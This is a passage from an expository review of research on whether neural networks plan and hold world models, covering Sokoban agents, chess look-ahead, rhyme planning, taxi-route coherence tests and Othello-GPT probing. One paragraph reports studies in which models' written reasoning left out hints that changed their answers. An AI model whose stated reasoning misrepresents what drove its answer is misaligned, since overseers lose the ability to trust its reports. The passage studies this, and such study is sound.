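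Another agent also passes that check. It keeps a running estimate of which second state is currently the good one. If it starts undecided and wins in *a*, the probability that *a* is the good state becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and a second win there raises it to about 0.94. It then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if *a* is probably good. This agent has a state representation but no model of what its actions do. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked much like the planner's over many trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both strategies to the data, but they had 100,000 simulated trials for each agent. They warn that real data sets are smaller and that real subjects may mix strategies or follow none of the candidates exactly.

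They don't think this undermines most of the human studies. Daw's subjects knew the structure of the task in advance and did only about 200 trials. That is probably too few to pick up the regularity that the imitators rely on, but animals often train for weeks.

A better design also reverses the transitions from time to time, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. The rule "if *a* is good, choose A" then fails about half the time. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, used this design with 17 mice over 230,237 trials. The mice behaved very differently from mice in a version with fixed transitions. They adjusted to reversed transitions slightly faster than to reversed rewards, and they tended to repeat a choice after it led to its usual state, as a planner that keeps relearning the transitions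 would. The best-fitting model combined planning and reinforcement with several other features, such as forgetting about options the mouse hadn't recently tried. The researchers also found that the mice needed the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, to update the planning strategy but not for simple reinforcement.

According to the mouse study, reversals prevent the imitating strategies. The 2015 paper more cautiously claims that they make pure imitation much more complex. The mouse task had three arrangements of rewards and two of transitions, so a system could feasibly learn to recognize all six situations and store the best choice for each. A convincing behavioural test needs so many combinations of rewards and transitions that storing a response to each would be harder than planning.

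### Sokoban and extra time to think

Sokoban is a puzzle game with a very large number of combinations. The player pushes boxes around a small walled grid and has to get each one onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban by reinforcement alone, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network, which they called DRC, has several layers that preserve the layout of the grid, and it can run them repeatedly before each move. The researchers deliberately set aside the question of mechanism. They asked instead whether the agent had three properties that one would expect of a planner:

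- **It copes with new layouts.** After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of unseen levels. An agent with built-in forward simulation solved 84%. DRC also lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes, having trained with four.
- **It learns from limited data.** When a large version trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate on new levels was 6.5 points lower than on the training levels. The gap for a small version was 33.5 points.
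- **It benefits from extra time.** The researchers forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

The first two properties are weak evidence of planning, since good rules of thumb can also generalize and be easy to learn. An ordinary image-processing network with no repeated computation solved 96% of the levels. Improvement with extra time is more informative, because a lookup table would give the same answer however long it had. The improvement shows that the agent was still computing something useful after it had seen the whole board, though it might not have been comparing actions. Each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring squares, so a network with a good rule of thumb might also improve as information about distant walls spreads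 across the grid.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent to determine whether it plans. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first trained probes to predict, from the network's activity, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe had 160 parameters and was given the activity at only one square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board, so the network itself did most of the computation needed to predict the agent's future moves.

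The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network first traced a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short one proved impossible. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions steadily better. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when the probes began to work well.

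The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, and altered the network's activity so that squares on the short route were marked "never" and one square at the start of the long route was marked with an arrow. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

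| Layer altered | Agent takes long route | Same, random directions | Box takes long route | Same, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions did better than one might expect, and their results varied a lot, so some must have disrupted the short route by accident. The trained directions still did clearly better. The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the network filled in the rest.

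This is good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it *evaluates* them is weaker, because it consists mainly of selected examples and the improvement with time. A network might extend a route where the squares are free and erase it where they aren't, without comparing two outcomes. Whether that counts as evaluation depends partly on the definition, since many search algorithms do little more. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

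### Flint's agent without a best model

Nobody has found a separate world model in the Sokoban network, and an agent can plan without storing one. Alex Flint made this point in reply to Wentworth's statement of the agent-structure problem. He starts with an agent that first builds a world model and then searches for a plan, and replaces it with one that repeats three steps:

1. Sample a number of possible world models.
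2. Score each by how well it fits the observations.
3. Adjust the current plan slightly in the direction that each model favours, giving more weight to models with higher scores.

The agent never stores a best model or a list of probabilities, but Flint argues that it should still arrive at the same plan as the original agent.

An agent that weighs two models can adjust its plan exactly as an agent that stores only their average would. Suppose a push opens a door with probability 0.8 according to one model and 0.1 according to the other, and that the door opens by itself with probability 0.3 in both. Based on its observations, the agent gives the models weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Each extra unit of probability that the plan assigns to pushing changes the chance that the door opens by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 under the first model and by 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 under the second. The weighted total is 0.45 −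 0.02 = 0.43, so the agent pushes more. An agent that stored the average probability of 0.73 would make the same adjustment, because 0.73 − 0.3 is also 0.43. With more complicated plans, the two agents could get stuck at different points, so they aren't guaranteed to behave the same way.

The construction refutes the claim that a good agent must have a lasting world model in a separate part, but it doesn't show that an agent can work without models or planning. Flint's agent constantly generates models and changes its plan according to what they predict. If someone tampered with its stored observations, its plan would change accordingly, even though it has no stored model to edit.

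Sampling models at random is also very wasteful, as Flint acknowledges. If the world has 20 independent yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible models, so the agent will find the right one about once in a million tries. It then throws that model away and has to find it again. A limit on computation would therefore favour agents that keep good models. But nobody has proved that the most efficient agent keeps modelling and planning separate, which Flint says would be very interesting to show.

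### Chess with and without search

Conventional chess engines plan explicitly by searching through possible moves and replies. Two 2024 results about networks that play without this search seemed to support opposite conclusions.

Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to imitate the judgements of Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the result as grandmaster-level play without search. The title of the DeepMind paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), suggests how to interpret this. Stockfish searched when it produced the training data, and the network learned to produce similar answers in one pass. Five years earlier, Guez and colleagues had asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly. If planning means comparing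 predicted results at the time of choice, excellent play can't show whether such a network plans. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* uses the label "long-term planning" for a position in which its own network finds a long king march from a famous Nigel Short game. The march looks planned, but a network could also find it by recognizing the type of position.

"Without search" describes the program around the network and doesn't specify what the network's layers compute. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines the network with search. They found that activity on the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. Certain components carried information from the squares of later moves to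 those of earlier ones. A simple probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

The researchers had picked these tactical puzzles because they are hard to solve without looking ahead. The study therefore shows that look-ahead occurs, but not how often. In a later study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also considers several lines of play instead of one, which brings it closer to comparing alternatives. But the look-ahead varied greatly from position to position.

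*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where Leela reaches a correct solution but drops it before its final output. The paper concludes that look-ahead still operates in these cases, but that learned preferences about what good moves look like override it. If so, bad moves as well as good ones are poor evidence of whether a network looks ahead.

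### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, so it might write most of a line of verse before it considers how to end it. In March 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers found that, before the model wrote the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. The model normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

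The model had just processed "grab it", so its activity would be expected to contain information about the rhyme. In Anthropic's experiment, changing that information changed the words leading up to the end of the line as well as the last word. The earlier words are important because the last word might have changed without any planning, if the model used the information only when it reached the end.

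*What's the plan?* (2026) uses this distinction to measure planning in other models. "Forward planning" creates a representation of the target, and "backward planning" adjusts the intermediate words so that they lead to it. Using 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families and 500 questions with known answers, the study reports evidence of such planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models differed in some ways but had a lot in common, and the study finds parallels with Anthropic's results. The rhyme result therefore seems unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

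*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two claims about a point in the network. The point is compatible with planning if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. It is a *causally active* planning site only if replacing its activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changes the output to that rhyme. The second standard is much better, but it tests only the rhyme itself. Evidence about the words leading up to the rhyme is still needed to rule out a model that uses the rhyme information only when producing the final word.

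Even the best of these experiments shows only that the model sets a target and writes towards it, which is less than planning as defined here. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active, which suggests that the model had alternatives, but nothing shows that it predicted the line each would produce and chose the better one. A writer who always picks the first rhyme that comes to mind and then writes towards it would show the same pattern.

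### Plans that a model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning, sometimes including explicit plans, before they answer or act. These plans do not necessarily make planning directly observable, because a written plan could be part of the mechanism that selects the action, a record of a choice made elsewhere in the network, or neither.

Suppose a model writes that the bridge is closed, so it will take the ferry. A researcher can change "closed" to "open" in the text and let the model continue. If it now takes the bridge, the sentence was helping to determine the action. If it still takes the ferry, the written reason wasn't determining the action, although it might still accurately describe a computation inside the network. To rule that out, the researcher would have to give the model different information about the bridge from the start and see whether its choice changes.

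Experiments on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer have given mixed results. In 2023, a team at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the final answer varied widely between tasks. In 2025, another Anthropic study added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may mention hints more or less often. The study shows that a model's reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer.

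Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, writing them must be part of the computation. A long plan for a hard problem is therefore probably better evidence of planning than a short justification for an easy choice. But a model can also depend on a plan it recalled from its training data, in which case the text guides its actions without the model having compared alternatives.

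In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose testing how agents respond to different kinds of error inserted into the results they get from software tools. They classify repeating the same failed call as model-free behaviour, and identifying the type of error and changing strategy as model-based behaviour. They have not yet run the test as a benchmark. As evidence of planning, it has the same weakness as the original two-step task, because an agent could pass by following a few fixed rules, such as "after a syntax error, correct the syntax" and "after a refusal, try another tool".

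In a harder version that borrows from the mouse experiment, the tester could tell the agent partway through a task that two tools had swapped functions, then look at its next call before any error had occurred. One success could still come from a simple rule for swapping names. Success across many unfamiliar changes, some of which matter only several steps later, would be much harder to explain without planning.

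## Testing whether a model's outputs fit a single world

A test for a world model has to compare many outputs, because each can be acceptable by itself even when they don't all fit a single world. Tests of planning, by contrast, usually depend on a few critical choices.

Suppose a town has two parallel streets, North Street and South Street, with five corners each, and a cross street joins each corner to the one opposite. A model receives the moves a driver has made from the western end of South Street and lists the moves the driver could make next. Both "north, east" and "east, north" lead to the second corner of North Street. After the first route, the model allows three more moves east. After the second, it allows only two more moves east and then a move south. All these moves are legal, but they imply that North Street has five corners if the driver took the first route and four if the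 driver took the second.

An even simpler model outputs "north" whenever the driver is on South Street and "south" whenever the driver is on North Street. Its turns are always legal, but they don't depend on how far along the street the driver is. A test that checked only whether the next turn was legal would give both models a perfect score.

### Two measures of coherence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures that detect these faults. Both rely on Myhill and Nerode's idea that histories lead to the same state when they allow the same continuations.

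The *compression* test compares two routes to the same state. The tester samples 30 continuations from the model after one route and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above a threshold, normally 1%. The pair fails if the model rejects even one continuation. The first model above fails because it accepts "east, east, east" after only one of the routes.

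*Distinction* tests whether the model tells apart routes that lead to different states. A driver can go east three times from the second corner of South Street but only twice from the third, so going east three times distinguishes the two corners. Recall is the share of such continuations that the model accepts from the corner where they are possible and rejects from the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real. The north-or-south model treats these two corners identically, so its recall for them is zero.

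A model can produce legal outputs at a high rate without tracking the state at all. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, and each sequence of directions begins by listing the ride's origin and destination. They trained one network on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides in 2014, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. To test how well the networks handled detours, the researchers replaced some of their turns with random legal ones.

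| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The share of turns that were legal rounds to 100%, although no network was perfect. Without detours, the first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of endpoints, but replacing 1% of its turns made almost a third of its rides invalid. Detours affected the random-walk network much less, but when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, only 51% of its rides were valid.

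The researchers also built a map from 6,400 rides that the random-walk network generated. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could. When a ride contained an impossible turn, the procedure added the false street that allowed the greatest number of the turns that followed. The finished map had streets labelled "northwest" that headed east, and streets that would have needed flyovers.

Occasional random errors might also produce a strange map, so the researchers corrupted correct rides at the same rate as the model's errors and reran the procedure. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan. This control rules out random errors as the explanation, but not errors with a common cause. For example, a driver who has a perfect map but keeps losing their place would also make errors that cluster together.

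### Board games and seating puzzles

A network can pass these measures. Vafa and colleagues also tested two networks that predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced a tenth of each network's moves with random legal ones, 97% of the first network's games stayed valid, but only 5% of the second's did. Championship players avoid many legal moves, so their games provide little evidence for distinguishing illegal moves from bad ones.

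The paper's tests of general language models, from 2024, are now out of date. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about how three people were seated, but its compression score was 0.21 because it often judged the same new clue differently after two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B.

### Teaching a model a small new task

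A model might produce coherent sequences without having learned anything it can reuse on other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this by briefly training a model on a new task and examining how it generalizes. In the two-street town, a tester could label a few corners as having a café, showing the model one route to each. If the model has learned the town's corners, it should predict the same cafés when the driver arrives by other routes. The tester would repeat this with many random sets of cafés so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set.

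In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training on a small new data set) to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them.

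The network predicted forces poorly in our solar system after seeing 1% of the true values. The researchers also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search can therefore find the law, though the network had the harder job of working out those values from a series of positions.

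In Othello, brief training on random labels revealed a bias towards legal moves rather than whole boards. Networks fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. A pretrained transformer was no better than an untrained one at giving the same label to the same board. But pretraining helped with other tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces, where it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. The network had therefore learned something useful about the board that the random labels didn't reveal.

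### Objections to the two studies

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the 2025 networks "foundation models", a term usually reserved for large models with many uses. The orbit network had only 109 million parameters and was trained only on orbits. In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three general models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) ten force values from each orbit, without saying what the values were. The models mostly predicted the rest poorly. This is weak evidence about what physics they had learned, because they might have done better if the prompt had mentioned forces.

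A more serious objection is that the orbit network may have had the wrong kind of input. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) point out that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. It had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and learned this too imprecisely to calculate distances well. The researchers trained new networks on continuous coordinates and added noise to keep errors from building up.

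What these networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100, a linear probe could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. Applying Newton's law requires only two recent positions, whereas fitting an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did, works better with more. The ellipse-fitting networks also made better long-range predictions.

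The 2025 study tested for Newton's model, so a network that had learned Kepler's could fail. Kepler's model is still limited, because an ellipse describes a planet's path but can't predict what a push would do to the planet. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits than the original study, and their probes show what information the networks contain but not whether the networks use it.

The 2024 measures depend on a probability threshold that Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call ad hoc. Vafa and colleagues had tried several thresholds and concluded that every taxi network was incoherent at all of them. For the random-walk network, however, the compression score rose from 0.16 at a threshold of 10% to 0.79 at 0.01%, where both distinction scores were still at least 0.97. These scores could support a milder conclusion about that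 network.

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by using an opponent that plays legal chess and tries to provoke an illegal reply. It succeeded against all 24 of their networks. One network, trained on 10 million random games by ordinary next-token prediction, made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the moves the network predicted, 67% when the opponent moved at random, and 97% when the opponent chose the moves most likely to cause a mistake. But this test checks only whether moves are legal, so the north-or-south model would pass an equivalent test in the two-street town.

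Some of the taxi results may also reflect how the network was trained. The original network made only one pass through the random walks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks were generally still improving after one pass, and the networks in that paper made six. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training networks to predict several turns at once improved their compression scores.

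### Tests on current language models

Tests published in 2026 still find incoherence, though they measure it differently. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had language models, including Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol, write explicit world models of games. Of the 134 world models that passed the validity checks, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference. With identical prompts and random sampling switched off, only 4 of 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference in all three attempts.

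Most of the mismatches came from added structure, which isn't always an error. For example, a six-state counter and a three-state counter can run the same coin gate. The variation between attempts is more informative, but a world model that a system writes on request may differ from whatever it uses to choose its actions.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could keep a simulated world running. The models had to turn the events of a continuing story into correct changes to the world, with the right causes and timing. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes another test, set in physical surroundings, in which leading models performed near chance when they had to reason several steps ahead, while people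 remained highly accurate.

So failures of this general kind have persisted. These tests don't show how today's models would score on the 2024 measures, so we can't use them to measure progress since GPT-4. They also involve long tasks with many parts, where a model could fail for several reasons.

### From failure to absence

A single failure on a test proves that a system has no faithful map only if every system with such a map would pass. That condition usually doesn't hold, since a system can fail for other reasons, just as a person with a good street map may still get lost in fog.

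A wrong output might come from a missing world model, from a partial or inaccurate one, or from a fault in using a good one. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in linguistics between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and *performance*, the use of it. Tired speakers, for example, make grammatical mistakes they would recognize at once. Chomsky's competence is internal to the speaker, whereas in the recovery theorems the word means success at tasks.

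Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the taxi networks and found the last of these in the one trained on random walks. They could accurately read almost all of Manhattan's intersections from its internal activity. They then altered that activity to move the network's encoded position to a different corner near the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network chose the turn that led from the new corner to the destination, compared with 8% when they used a random intersection. The network therefore used a detailed internal map to choose its turns.

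The network made errors because it lost track of its location. It encodes thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and on unfamiliar rides the pattern for the current intersection can become too weak to stand out. The network then sometimes named a turn that was legal at some other intersection. The rides used to build the strange map typically started 32 moves from the destination, whereas training rides started 9 moves away.

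Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network had encoded the correct shared corner after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, during difficult continuations. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the compression score dropped from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network treated one corner as two different corners.

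By the same method, only 13% of intersections could be read reliably from one of the two networks trained on shortest routes and 17% from the other, compared with over 99% from the random-walk network. The shortest-route networks did encode the direction of the destination. Their maps may have been poor, but failing to read a map from a network doesn't prove that it lacks one.

The 2024 results still correctly describe behaviour. Like the betting program with a bug, the random-walk network uses an accurate model, but its policy doesn't encode that model correctly.

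### A test that separates the causes

Suppose a model of the two-street town makes mistakes on long routes. A tester who can only observe its outputs could run three tests. The first is to compare short routes to the same corner. The second is to start a new route from the corner the driver had reached when a long route went wrong, with the same destination, so that the model no longer has to keep track of the earlier turns. The third is to give the model a few examples showing that one street has closed, then check other routes that use it.

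| Cause of mistakes | Short routes to the same corner | Fresh start on a long route | One street closes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No map | Answers conflict | Little improvement | Only routes like the examples change |
| Partial or inaccurate map | Answers agree, with the same streets missing or wrong | The same mistakes return | Other routes change too |
| Fault in using a good map | Answers agree and are right | Most mistakes disappear | Other short routes change, long ones less reliably |

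Each of these expectations has exceptions. A model that stored only the legal turns at each corner might also improve after a fresh start, so the tester should ask where a series of turns leads as well as which turn is legal. A model with a good map might be slow to learn about the closure. The short routes should come from a large random selection, or the model may have memorized the answers.

A real system can also have more than one fault. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the random-walk network's signal for its correct position, its success rate on the hardest detours rose from 63% to 72%, and its compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This confirms that losing track of its position caused some of the failures. The remaining failures could have other causes, or the repair may have been incomplete.

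### What a pass would establish

If a model passed all these tests, its answers would be consistent with one map over the routes and changes tested. Many mechanisms could produce such answers, including a large enough lookup table. Success on some streets is also weak evidence of success on others, as Lu and colleagues' certificates for separate transitions illustrate.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes a hope that success in areas where scientists know the truth will justify more trust in areas where they don't. Success would justify that trust to the extent that the new problems resemble the tested ones. The chess results show how much this resemblance can matter. The same network looked fairly reliable against one opponent and almost always failed against another, although both opponents played only legal moves.

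## What evidence from inside the system adds

A researcher with access to a network's internal activity can record the steps between input and output, and change one while keeping the input the same. This can distinguish systems that would give the same answer to every question, such as the two door programs that place the same bets. A trained network doesn't come with labels for what its activity encodes, so researchers have to work that out first.

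### Reading a network's activity

The usual method is probing, which takes four steps:

1. Choose a quantity, such as whether a square on a game board is empty, and collect inputs for which the true value is available.
2. Run the network on those inputs and record its activity at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the quantity from the recorded activity. A linear probe multiplies each activity value by a weight, adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest score.
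4. Test the probe on new inputs, and compare its accuracy with that of the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

An accurate probe shows that a network's activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. A door robot with a camera might encode how bright the room is because brightness affects the image. A probe could then estimate the time of day fairly well, even though the robot's choice between pushing and waiting never depends on it.

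The probe may also be calculating the quantity itself instead of reading it from the network. In a board game, the list of moves determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the position from any activity that preserves the moves. Keeping the probe simple makes this less likely, and the comparison with an untrained network helps to detect it. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check: training the same kind of probe on labels randomly assigned to words. Training would not have led the network to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorizing them. Its success with the real quantity is then weaker evidence that the network encodes that quantity.

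### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, which a list of past moves doesn't show directly.

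Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether it was just memorizing games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

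They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, not much better than the 27.6% for an untrained network at the same layer. Slightly more complex probes, with one hidden layer, had an error rate of 1.7% at their best layer, compared with 26.2% for the untrained network. Since these probes did so badly on the untrained network, they weren't simply calculating the board from the moves, and training had made the board much easier to read from the network.

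### Editing the board

To test whether the network used this encoding, Li and colleagues changed it. They left the list of moves alone and adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The next layer tended to restore the original disc, because it also drew on activity that they hadn't edited, so they repeated the edit at every later layer. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared those with the network's top eight predictions, and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

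Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding in the same network. Linear probes trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, were 99.6% accurate at the best layer. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. A linear probe for colour would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to classify colour instead of ownership. When any probe finds nothing, it may likewise have been trained on the wrong quantity.

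With a linear encoding, the researchers could change a disc by adding a fixed vector to the activity at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*,

where *x* is the original activity, *d* is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change.

| Study and edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, one disc, board reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
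| 2022, one disc, board unreachable in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| 2023, change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| 2023, remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| 2023, late in the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

These results are strong evidence that the network uses its encoding of the board to predict legal moves. The results from unreachable boards are the strongest, because the network can't have stored a response to a position that never occurs.

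The network's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the late-game predictions, so the network probably combines more than one method.

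### Many local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) asked how the network works out the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board. Their best guess is that it applies many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, instead of one compact procedure. Under one such rule, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 doesn't belong to the opponent, and later layers have to correct the error.

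Lin and colleagues found similar rules for legal moves. Othello has 1,036 local patterns that can make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal line of the opponent's discs with one's own disc at the end. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Disabling a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other moves. They acknowledge that the network might also have learned a compact procedure.

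A reader of the post replied that any fast parallel program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks. On this view, it matters whether some short description generates all the checks. Another reader pointed out that the network can't use its finished board from one move to calculate the next board, because the finished board appears only in layers that are too late. It has to work from partial results, and it can do so by using rules that are usually right.

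The local rules are therefore compatible with the network encoding the board and using it, since the rules for legal moves could take that encoding as input. They count against the stronger claim that the network has learned one general rule for flipping discs. The difference could matter in unusual positions, where a general rule would still work but a collection of local rules might have gaps. Lin and colleagues suggest that such gaps might explain the network's rare illegal moves, but they didn't test this.

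### What later work adds to the dispute

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees, which make a short series of yes-or-no checks on the board, to describe how active neurons are. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. The network remained accurate when the researchers replaced such neurons with the matching trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

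Singh and colleagues also disabled only the neurons for a single pattern. On the 48 squares away from the centre, this cut a move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal. In positions where only a different pattern made it legal, the figure was 0.8%. The rules are therefore part of the mechanism, but disabling the neurons that seemed to detect a pattern usually did not eliminate the moves it made legal, so something else must also support those moves. Singh and colleagues mention one kind of mechanism that their trees miss, the circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which Maar (2025) studied in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*.

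Other networks also encode the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned similar features of the board. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read a board even from a one-layer network. Such a shallow network can't update the board move by move through dozens of moves, so a readable board is weak evidence of step-by-step updating.

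The encoding is also uneven. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that probes recover a square less accurately when it has no effect on which moves are legal next. They measured three influences that could lead a network to encode a square during training:

- The square helps to predict the next move.
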